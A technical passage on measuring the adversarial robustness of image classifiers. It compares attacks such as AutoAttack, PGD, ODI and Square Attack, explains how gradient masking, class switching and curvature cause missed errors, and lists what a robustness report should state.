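Changing the loss has a far larger effect on a model with masked gradients. Switching from APGD on cross-entropy to targeted APGD exposed 47 more errors on Mądry's CIFAR-10 model and 3,386 more on the adversarial interpolation model. Another network, trained with a modified cross-entropy, had 89.48% accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy and 0.00% under targeted APGD.

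Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without adapting it to any of them. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. The exception was Qin and colleagues' network, trained with the local linearity regularizer, on which their own MultiTargeted attack had lowered accuracy slightly more than AutoAttack did.

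These corrections rearranged the ranking. The ranks below are among 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at ε = 8/255.

| Model | Accuracy in the original paper | Rank | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 1 | 36.45% | 17 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 2 | 26.93% | 22 |
| Carmon, 28 layers | 62.5% | 3 | 59.53% | 1 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 4 | 36.64% | 16 |
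| Local linearity regularizer | 52.81% | 13 | 52.84% | 5 |
| Mądry | 47.04% | 17 | 44.04% | 10 |

Three of the four models with the highest published accuracies were less robust than Mądry's, which was the oldest method in the table. Some of the original evaluations used only part of the test set, but that can't explain differences of 24 to 40 points.

AutoAttack can also miss many adversarial examples. On the k-winners-take-all network, it left accuracy at 18.50%, but Croce and Hein reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images by running Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

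### Classifiers that give random answers

The rule for combining attacks must change if a classifier adds randomness, because the same perturbed image may cause an error on one run but not the next. Suppose a classifier gets an image wrong 10% of the time, whatever the attack does. Over 20 tries, it has an 88% chance of making at least one error, so counting any error as a successful attack would make the model look far less robust than it is.

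To test randomised defences, Croce and Hein classified each perturbed image five times, kept the version that the model got wrong most often, and reported the average accuracy on these versions. They also averaged 20 gradients for each APGD step to reduce the noise in its direction. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a small random change can undo the error. In seven of nine tests, accuracy fell more than 10 points below the published value. APGD on cross-entropy was the strongest attack in every test, probably because it keeps lowering the classifier's confidence in the true class after the first error.

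### A procedure for deciding when to stop

No number of failed attacks proves that an image is robust, so a tester has to decide how many missed errors would matter. If one model leads another by 200 images, a handful of missed errors will not change the conclusion. If it leads by five, they might. With that number in mind, the tester can proceed as follows:

1. Run a fixed ensemble such as AutoAttack. For each broken image, save the perturbed version and the name of the attack.
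2. Attack the remaining images with a different kind of method. After gradient attacks, this could be a longer gradient-free search. After attacks on one loss, it could be another loss or a different way of choosing starting points. Count the new errors.
3. Repeat the strongest attacks with new random seeds and count the new errors again.
4. Compare the combined accuracy with that of the best single attack.
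5. Stop when both a new kind of attack and new seeds find far fewer errors than would change the conclusion.

Restarting an attack with new seeds is not enough on its own. On the adversarial interpolation model, 100 restarts of PGD left accuracy at about 70%, but step 2 would have revealed the problem immediately.

Gowal and colleagues had nearly finished their search on the TRADES model after running MultiTargeted. Adding PGD and PGD+MT and pooling the results took up to 380,000 more gradient evaluations per image and lowered accuracy only from 53.07% to 53.05%. If they had started with PGD, the other attacks would have added 65 errors instead of two. A small number of new errors is therefore weak evidence that a search is nearly finished, unless the added attack is at least as strong as the earlier ones. Even this search was incomplete, since later attacks reduced the same model's accuracy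 to 53.01%.

A large gap in step 4 is a sign that each attack misses many errors, and that the combination probably does too. The gap was 194 images on the k-winners-take-all network, where the longer Square Attack then lowered accuracy by about ten more points. But the gap doesn't predict how many errors remain. On three CIFAR-10 models with gaps of 65 to 119 images, Adaptive Auto Attack later lowered accuracy by another 22 to 33 images. On the TRADES model, which had a gap of two images, it lowered accuracy by another seven.

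The overlap between two attacks gives a rough estimate of how many breakable images both have missed. Suppose that, among the images an ensemble failed to break, one new attack breaks 60 and another breaks 50, with 40 in common. The second attack breaks two thirds of the images that the first one breaks. If it also breaks two thirds of all the remaining breakable images, there are 75 of them. The two attacks together break 70, so five are left. The true remainder is probably higher, because two gradient attacks tend to break the same easy images and miss the same hard ones.

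For some small models, a proof can bound how many adversarial examples the search has missed. One of the MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested has a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 93.96%, so it missed adversarial examples for at most 64 of the 10,000 images. The best gradient attack alone reduced accuracy to 94.88%, so it missed them for at most 156 images.

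### Current practice

RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at one fixed ε. For attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel, ε is usually 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Running the full AutoAttack ensemble on large networks takes a lot of compute, and some papers use a shortened version.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, left out FAB, reduced the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40, and tested only a quarter of the CIFAR images. Wang estimates that these changes make the reported accuracies about 0.5 points higher than on RobustBench, but argues that they don't affect comparisons because every model was tested the same way.

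That estimate combines a weaker attack with a smaller sample. With 2,500 of the 10,000 test images, chance shifts the accuracy of a model near 70% by about 0.8 points up or down. One of the comparison models, a 70-layer CIFAR-10 network, had 71.3% accuracy in Wang's test and about 70.7% under the full AutoAttack. But a 28-layer CIFAR-100 network had 38.6% in Wang's test, lower than the 39.18% under the full AutoAttack for what appears to be the same model. A shorter attack can't find more errors on the same images except by chance, so most of that difference must come from the sample.

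Using the same images for every model largely removes the sampling problem, but the shorter attack may still miss more errors on one model than on another. This risk is greater for Wang's own defence, which classifies an image by its distance to a typical example of each class and computes those examples partly from its predictions for the other images in the batch. A small change in one image can switch a prediction and make the outputs jump, so the gradients are unreliable. Wang therefore attacked two substitute models with smoother outputs, tested the resulting images on the real defence, and added Square Attack. This follows the advice to try a different kind of attack.

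With those extra attacks, the defence improved on the original CIFAR models by 0.4 to 5.6 points. The largest gains are unlikely to come from the shorter attack alone, but the smallest are no bigger than the effect Wang estimated for it. The k-winners-take-all network also had outputs that changed abruptly, and a longer Square Attack removed more than half of its remaining accuracy, so the same test would be useful here. The tester should also keep the batches fixed, because the defence may classify the same perturbed image differently in another batch.

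Leaving out FAB makes little difference on most ordinary models, but it's riskier on models with unusual gradients. FAB was the strongest attack in the combination on several of those, including the one trained with bilateral adversarial training.

### Ensembles that look for the smallest perturbation

A leaderboard based on one ε says nothing about smaller or larger perturbations. The ensembles by Scionis and colleagues avoid this limit, because their attacks look for the smallest perturbation, as FAB does. For each image, the tester keeps the smallest distance d that any attack found. The robust accuracy at any ε is then

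share of images that the classifier gets right without an attack and for which d > ε

Suppose the smallest perturbations found for three images are 3, 6 and 11 brightness levels. Two images count as robust at ε = 4, one at ε = 8 and none at ε = 12. Taking the smallest distance for each image applies the earlier rule for combining attacks at every ε at once.

The ensembles have budgets of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so a tester can continue an earlier run with a larger budget. One of the attacks is a version of APGD that shrinks its perturbation ball after finding an error and enlarges it otherwise.

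At RobustBench's usual ε, these ensembles are not clearly better than AutoAttack. The results below are for the 12,000-pass ensembles on 13 models that Scionis and colleagues did not use when designing the ensembles.

| Measure of the perturbation | Models on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack | Average accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pixel change (ℓ∞) | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |
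| Euclidean length (ℓ2) | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| Sum of all changes (ℓ1) | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |

A lower accuracy means a stronger attack, so the ensemble was slightly weaker than AutoAttack when changes were measured by the largest pixel change, as they were for most of the models in earlier sections. Scionis and colleagues tested 1,000 images per model, and the difference averaged only two images. The largest was nine, on an ImageNet network. AutoAttack also needed less computation, with an average of at most 6,691 passes per image on these models, because it can stop at the first error inside the ball. However, one run of the ensemble covers every ε, while AutoAttack has to run again for each new one.

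Of the ensemble's 12,000 passes for the largest pixel change, 8,700 go to random restarts and, surprisingly, only 100 to runs aimed at a chosen wrong class. In AutoAttack, 18 of the 19 gradient runs are aimed at a chosen wrong class. Scionis and colleagues chose the ensemble's division for its results over all perturbation sizes, so runs aimed at separate classes may still be the better choice at one fixed ε. This could also explain why AutoAttack did slightly better there.

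Robustness rankings can depend on ε even when the attacks are reliable. When Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack with different limits on the largest pixel change, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places in the ranking. They found only one pair of models whose order reversed above the usual ε, so most of the changes must occur at smaller values.

They also propose a way to save computation when comparing a new model with an established one. If the new model has lower accuracy at every ε after 4,000 passes than the old one has after 12,000, they reject the new model without further attacks. More passes can only lower the new model's curve, so this decision is safe as long as the old model's measured curve is accurate. But that curve is also an upper bound, and if the old model has masked gradients, its true accuracy could be lower than the new model's. Scionis and colleagues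 acknowledge that the ensembles, which contain only gradient attacks, don't test such defences reliably. A tester should run Square Attack on both models before rejecting either.

### What a robustness report should state

A reader can judge a robust accuracy only if the report describes the search behind it. It should give:

- the exact released parameters of the model, and any processing of the images before classification;
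- the measure of perturbation size, the value of ε, and preferably results for several values;
- the number of test images and how the tester chose them;
- each attack's loss, number of steps, step sizes, restarts and target classes, along with the random seeds;
- the version of any standard ensemble and every change to it, since the introduction to Croce and Hein's paper mentions five restarts for each gradient attack while the AutoAttack in their experiments uses none;
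- the maximum and average numbers of forward and backward passes per image, including those that compute no gradient;
- the accuracy under each attack and under all of them combined, with the number of errors that only one attack found;
- the number of new errors from the last kind of attack added and from the last set of new seeds;
- for a classifier with random outputs, how many times the tester ran it on each image and what counted as an error.

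The perturbed images are also worth publishing. Anyone can then confirm the errors with one forward pass per image, and the next tester can use all their compute on the images for which no attack has succeeded yet.

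## What the missed errors reveal about the loss landscape

When PGD fails on an image and another attack succeeds, comparing the two can show why PGD got stuck. There are three main causes:

- Class switching: the margin loss follows different wrong classes in different parts of the perturbation ball, so it can have several peaks even if each class's logit difference has only one.
- Curvature: the logit difference of a single class has several peaks.
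- Gradient masking: the gradient is zero or points the wrong way, so the run stops before it reaches a useful peak.

### Class switching in a linear model

The earlier one-pixel example could have at most two peaks, because an interval has two ends. With two pixels, a linear model can have four. Let u and v be the changes to the pixels, from −1 to 1 in units of ε, and let the four wrong classes have the logit differences

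d(1) = −0.9 + 0.4u + 0.4v

d(2) = −0.9 − 0.4u + 0.4v

d(3) = −0.9 + 0.4u − 0.4v

d(4) = −0.9 − 0.5u − 0.5v

| Corner (u, v) | Leading wrong class | Margin loss | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | −0.1 | correct |
| (−1, 1) | 2 | −0.1 | correct |
| (1, −1) | 3 | −0.1 | correct |
| (−1, −1) | 4 | 0.1 | class 4 (error) |

Every corner is a local maximum of the margin loss. A run keeps increasing the difference for whichever wrong class leads at its starting point, and class 4 leads in only 28% of the ball. Four random restarts therefore find the error 73% of the time, while a single run that targets class 4 always finds it.

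With more pixels, the number of classes limits the number of peaks. At any peak of the margin loss, some class t has the largest logit difference. Nearby, d(t) can't exceed the margin loss, so d(t) has a peak there too. A linear function has only one peak in the ball, provided every pixel affects it, so each wrong class can account for at most one peak. A linear model with ten classes thus has at most nine, however large the image. (This limit applies to the margin loss but not to the cross-entropy.)

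Gowal and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. On four models, they varied how many classes MultiTargeted attacked and gave ordinary PGD the same total number of 200-step runs. On three of the models, MultiTargeted was clearly stronger even when it attacked only the two wrong classes with the highest logits, using 20 runs for each. The 40 PGD runs could have followed either class, but for some images nearly all of them probably followed the one that no perturbation could reach.

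### Curvature within one class

Most image classifiers contain ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Melamed and colleagues point out that such a network is exactly linear in any region where no unit's input changes sign. Over larger distances, units switch on and off, and each switch can bend the logit surface.

Two ReLU units are enough to create a second peak. Suppose there is only one wrong class, let s be the average of u and v, and let

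d = −0.5 + 0.7 · max(0, s) + 0.3 · max(0, −s)

This difference is 0.2 at (1, 1), where the classifier is wrong, and −0.2 at (−1, −1), where it is correct. Between the two corners it falls to −0.5. Half of all random starting points have a negative s, and PGD climbs from them to (−1, −1) and misses the error. Attacking each wrong class separately can't help, because there is only one wrong class. The tester needs more restarts or a better way to choose starting points.

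The effect of curvature depends on the size of the perturbation ball. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) reports simulations with two-dimensional inputs and two-layer networks. When the inputs had a scale of only 0.01, the loss surface had one local optimum. At larger scales it had many, and runs took many steps to escape poor positions. Shrinking the perturbation relative to the input made the surface more regular again.

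The size of the perturbation ball may be one reason MNIST models behave differently from CIFAR-10 models. The usual ε is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, or about 0.031, on CIFAR-10, so the MNIST ball is almost ten times as wide. The gap between a smoothly curved surface and its linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance, so the same curvature would produce a gap about 90 times as large at the edge of the MNIST ball. But the networks also differ in design and training, so ball size is probably not the whole explanation.

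### Gradients that stop the run early

In both examples above, the gradient reliably leads to a peak, even if it is the wrong one. With masked gradients, a run may hardly move. For example, suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels. Small changes to a pixel usually leave the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays at its starting point.

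Masking can also come from small ripples on a surface that otherwise rises steadily. Suppose the image has one pixel and one wrong class, with

d = −0.5 + 0.6u + 0.02 · sin(100u)

The ripples change d by at most 0.02, but they are so steep that the gradient points away from the error over 40% of the interval. They also create about 32 local maxima, and a run with small steps stops at the nearest one. Larger steps can get past the ripples, and so can a search that compares the loss at distant points without using gradients.

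The ripples are technically a form of curvature, but in practice they trap nearly every run close to where it began, whereas the two-ReLU surface has large basins that a few restarts can sample.

### How linear robust classifiers are

If the logits were exactly linear in the ball, curvature could not cause any missed errors. Gowal and colleagues tested how close several models come to being linear. They took ten test images, chose 100 random points in the ball around each image, and computed the gradient of every logit at those points. For each image and logit, they stacked the 100 gradients as the rows of a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much the rows extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions.

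For example, with two pixels and two points, the gradients might be (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). The singular values are 1.41 and 0.28. The second is a fifth of the first because the gradients point in nearly the same direction. If both gradients were (1, 0.2), the second singular value would be zero. For a linear model, all 100 gradients are identical, so only one singular value is above zero.

The singular values fell off faster for the three CIFAR-10 models than for the MNIST models, which suggests that the CIFAR-10 models are closer to linear. Among the MNIST models, the small one looked more linear than the two larger ones. The models that looked more linear are also the ones on which MultiTargeted beat PGD.

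Gowal and colleagues also plotted the logits around one MNIST and one CIFAR-10 image. Each plot shows a plane through the image, with one axis pointing toward the worst perturbation PGD had found and the other in a random direction. Within the ball, the CIFAR-10 logits looked almost linear. But the plane covers only two of the CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 dimensions, so the plot would not show a peak elsewhere.

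A more serious weakness of the singular values is that they can miss curvature. Gowal and colleagues state that a model with only one nonzero singular value is linear, but this isn't always true. In the two-ReLU example, the gradient changes length and sign but always lies along the same diagonal. The matrix therefore has one nonzero singular value, even though the surface has two peaks and half of all PGD runs fail. A sharp fall in the singular values is necessary for near-linearity but not sufficient. Comparing the gradients' signs and lengths as well would reveal this kind of curvature.

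The 100 points were also random, and random noise barely changes a robust model's logits, so the test may miss curvature along the paths that attacks follow. However, Melamed and colleagues report that, for other models, a linear approximation predicted the outputs well after both random and adversarial steps.

Qin and colleagues trained a 28-layer CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples and tracked the gap between the loss and its linear approximation within the ball, at ε = 8/255. The gap was on the order of 10 when training used one or two steps of PGD, and on the order of 0.1 with four or more. How a model is trained can therefore determine whether curvature is a serious obstacle. Even with a gap of 0.1, an attack could miss some errors, because a small change in the loss is enough to misclassify an image near the decision boundary. These measurements used training images, and the loss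 surface around test images may be less regular.

Near-linearity would explain why PGD misses only about one image in a hundred on ordinary CIFAR-10 models, and why targeting classes one at a time finds most of the errors it misses. But it can't explain why PGD overstates the accuracy of some defences by tens of percentage points.

### Final losses from different starting points

A more direct approach is to attack one image many times and compare the final losses. Tashiro and colleagues did this for a CIFAR-10 image and a model they had trained adversarially, using 100 uniformly random starting points and 100 from ODI. The margin loss was always close to −1.0 at the random starting points but covered a much wider range at the ODI points. After attacks with 20 steps in total, the final losses still varied more across the ODI runs than across the random ones.

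The final losses on this image differ, so either the margin loss has several peaks or some runs had not reached a peak. Some runs may well have stopped short, because 20 steps are few and the ODI runs began from very different losses. The wider range also includes low values, which is consistent with Tashiro and colleagues' observation that a single ODI restart can be worse than a random one. Only the upper end of the range matters for finding errors.

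On a linear ten-class model, completed runs on the margin loss can end at no more than nine different values, so a histogram of final losses with a few sharp spikes is compatible with class switching alone. If the values remain spread out after much longer runs with shrinking steps, the surface is probably curved. It also helps to record the leading wrong class at the end of each run, since completed runs that end with the same class can't have different final losses on a linear model.

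### Why concentrated losses do not rule out missed errors

Mądry and colleagues tested 100,000 random starting points per image, and their result seems to conflict with everything above. The final losses were close together on all five images from each dataset, which led them to conjecture that other gradient attacks would do little better than PGD.

The histograms show the cross-entropy, which doesn't determine whether the classifier is wrong. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.40 at two local maxima, so the cross-entropy is 0.92 at both. The classifier is wrong at the first if another class has a probability of 0.45, but right at the second if two other classes have 0.30 each. With ten classes, this ambiguity exists for every cross-entropy between about 0.69 and 2.30. Below this range, the true class has a probability above one half, so the classifier is right. Above it, some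 other class must be more probable than the true class, so the classifier is wrong.

Cross-entropy also compresses the differences between images' margins when the classifier is confident. If only two classes have noticeable probability, margin losses of −3 and −2 give cross-entropies of 0.05 and 0.13, so a one-unit gap in margin loss is barely visible in a histogram of cross-entropy values.

In their own MNIST results, about 250 of the 10,000 images withstood a single 100-step run but not 20 such runs. For those images, whether a run caused an error depended on its starting point, even if the runs had similar losses.

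The starting points were also less varied than their number suggests. Consider again a logit that depends linearly on 3,072 pixel values with weights of equal size. For uniform noise to raise this logit by even a tenth of the largest possible amount, it would have to exceed 9.6 standard deviations, which has a probability below 10⁻²⁰. In practice, none of the 100,000 starting points would do so. ODI aims for changes many times larger in its first two steps. An attack can therefore reach some basins easily from ODI points although uniform sampling would essentially never start a run in them. (If a few pixels carry most of the weight, random noise moves the logit further.)

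Finally, five images is a very small sample. The strongest attacks on Mądry's CIFAR-10 model broke 118 more of the 10,000 test images than a short, tuned PGD attack did. Five randomly chosen images would include at least one of those 118 only about 6% of the time.

So the later errors are compatible with the concentration that Mądry and colleagues observed. The conjecture that PGD comes close to the best gradient-based attack has held up fairly well for their CIFAR-10 model, since 118 images are only 1.2 percentage points. It was less reliable as a general rule, because on some later defences other gradient attacks found thousands of errors that PGD had missed.

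### What biased starting directions suggest

On some defences, the direction of the first steps has a large effect. Liu and colleagues compared random starts with ODI, using the same loss, step sizes and four runs of 25 steps for both. ODI added only its two initialization steps. The table also includes AutoAttack, which had a much larger budget.

| Training method | PGD, random starts | PGD, ODI starts | AutoAttack |
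|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 54.02% | 53.31% | 53.08% |
| MMA | 47.78% | 42.42% | 41.51% |
| Feature scattering | 54.63% | 42.91% | 36.62% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 56.04% | 43.15% | 34.22% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 66.72% | 49.35% | 36.45% |
| Manifold regularization | 52.77% | 19.73% | 1.35% |

ODI lowered accuracy by 33 points on the manifold regularization model and by 0.7 points on TRADES. This difference is hard to explain unless many of the manifold regularization model's errors lie in basins that random starts rarely reach.

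Successful ODI draws tended to lower the true class's logit on most models but raise it on the MMA, feature scattering, adversarial interpolation and manifold regularization models.

This bias is evidence against a loss surface with one peak for each class, because on such a surface the starting point wouldn't affect whether a completed run aimed at a reachable class succeeds. It also suggests that class switching is not the only problem, since raising the true class's logit alone lowers all the logit differences equally and doesn't change the order of the wrong classes. The other logits also change in a real network, so this argument is only suggestive, but a curved surface would explain the bias more naturally.

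In their main text, Liu and colleagues call gradient masking a potential reason, but in their appendix they state outright that the manifold regularization model masks its gradients. They report no separate test of this. Any masking must be only partial, because ODI found thousands of further errors by following the model's gradients, both in its first steps and in the PGD run that follows.

Similarly, Square Attack did much worse on the adversarial interpolation model than targeted gradient attacks did. A tester who saw PGD fail on this model might suspect that the gradients were useless and switch to gradient-free attacks, but a different loss, larger steps and better starting points would work far better.

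### Trying to count the maxima directly

Few of these experiments set out to count local maxima, but *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests whether there is more than one. Its attack repeatedly picks one value in the image at random, increases it, and keeps the change if the loss doesn't fall. Once the classifier makes an error, the attack ends this search and refines the perturbation. Different random seeds produced different successful perturbations. The paper concludes that the problem is multimodal, meaning it has several separate local optima, because a local search on a problem with one optimum would always end at the same perturbation.

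That reasoning holds only if every run reaches an optimum. Suppose a linear classifier with two pixels makes an error whenever their increases add up to more than 1. A run from one seed might stop just beyond (0.7, 0.3) and a run from another just beyond (0.4, 0.6). The perturbations differ even though the logit difference has a single peak and the boundary is a straight line. Unless the refinement stage moves both to the same best point, their difference shows only that many perturbations cause errors.

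The experiment also allowed changes of up to 1, the full range from black to white. Even if the loss surface has many optima over that range, it may have only one inside a ball of 8/255. To test for multiple optima in the usual setting, a tester would have to run each attack within the ball until the loss levels off, then check that no small move increases it.

### Reading the pattern of gains

Testers usually know only which change to an attack produced more errors. The table gives the most likely cause for each pattern, assuming the tester changed one part of the attack at a time and, where possible, kept the number of gradient evaluations equal.

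| Change that finds many new errors | Likely cause | Model with this pattern | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More random restarts | Curvature or class switching, with errors in small basins | Mądry, MNIST | Runs are too short to finish reliably |
| A separate run for each wrong class | Class switching | TRADES, CIFAR-10 | The old loss had a weak gradient |
| ODI starts with the same loss | Basins that random starts rarely reach | Manifold regularization | ODI's large first steps did part of the attack |
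| A gradient-free attack | Gradient masking | k-winners-take-all | The new attack had more computation or made larger moves |
| Longer runs or other step sizes | Runs stopped short of a peak | Logit squeezing, MNIST | Larger steps carried runs into other basins |
| None of these | Few errors remain | TRADES after a long search | All the attacks share a weakness |

A successful gradient-free attack doesn't prove gradient masking. Square Attack did well on Mądry's MNIST model, where ordinary PGD also works but needs many restarts. Masking is the better explanation if gradient attacks still do much worse after the tester has tuned their step sizes and tried other losses and starting points.

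Longer runs can also be misleading because PGD with a fixed step size may circle a peak without reaching it. If the peak is at 0.05 and the step is 0.1, a run that starts at 0 alternates between 0 and 0.1. Smaller steps would then find an error close to the peak without entering a new basin. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) uses such behaviour to end runs early without weakening the attack. It also says that strong PGD attacks may need a limit of thousands of steps for an accurate estimate. On the Mądry and TRADES models, 1,000 steps had added little, so the need for long runs seems to vary between models.

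Success rates also don't measure how many maxima the loss has. PGD succeeds every time on an image whose loss has 50 maxima if all of them are errors, but it can fail in every run on an image with one maximum if the gradients are zero. Changing the loss may also find an error without involving a new basin. In the earlier two-pixel example, every cross-entropy run ended at the same corner, but a run on either class's logit difference could climb from that corner to an error.

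A pattern across the whole test set can also hide different causes on different images. Targeting each class separately may find adversarial examples for one group of images and ODI for another, even if the model's accuracy is the same under both attacks.

### Checking one image along a straight line

When another attack breaks an image that PGD failed on, the tester can look for the cause on that image directly. This requires saving the point where PGD stopped and the adversarial example that the other attack found. The line between them stays inside the perturbation ball, and the tester can compute the logits at any point along it with one forward pass.

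The three examples from the start of this section give clearly different results:

| Example and quantity | PGD's last point | ¼ of the way | ½ | ¾ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four wrong classes, margin loss | −0.10 | −0.50 | −0.90 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| Four wrong classes, d(4) | −1.90 | −1.40 | −0.90 | −0.40 | 0.10 |
| Two ReLU units, d | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.50 | −0.15 | 0.20 |
| Ripples, d | −0.85 | −0.64 | −0.37 | −0.14 | 0.09 |

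In the linear example, the margin loss dips but the difference for class 4 rises all the way, so the run had followed another class when it should have followed class 4. In the ReLU example, the difference for the only wrong class dips, which is evidence of curvature. In the ripple example, the difference rises from each of these widely spaced points to the next, even though the gradient at PGD's last point is zero. Closely spaced points would show the ripples.

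Mądry and colleagues examined lines between pairs of local maxima and found that the cross-entropy fell in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point. This confirms that the runs had not all ended on one flat plateau. The dip could come from a change in the leading wrong class or from curvature, and they did not report which wrong class led at each end.

A curved path may connect two peaks even if the loss dips along the straight line between them. To check, the tester can start new PGD runs at several points along the line, using the original loss and small steps. If runs from the first half return to the harmless maximum and runs from the second half reach the error, the boundary between the two basins lies near the middle. If the run from PGD's last point succeeds, the original attack stopped too early.
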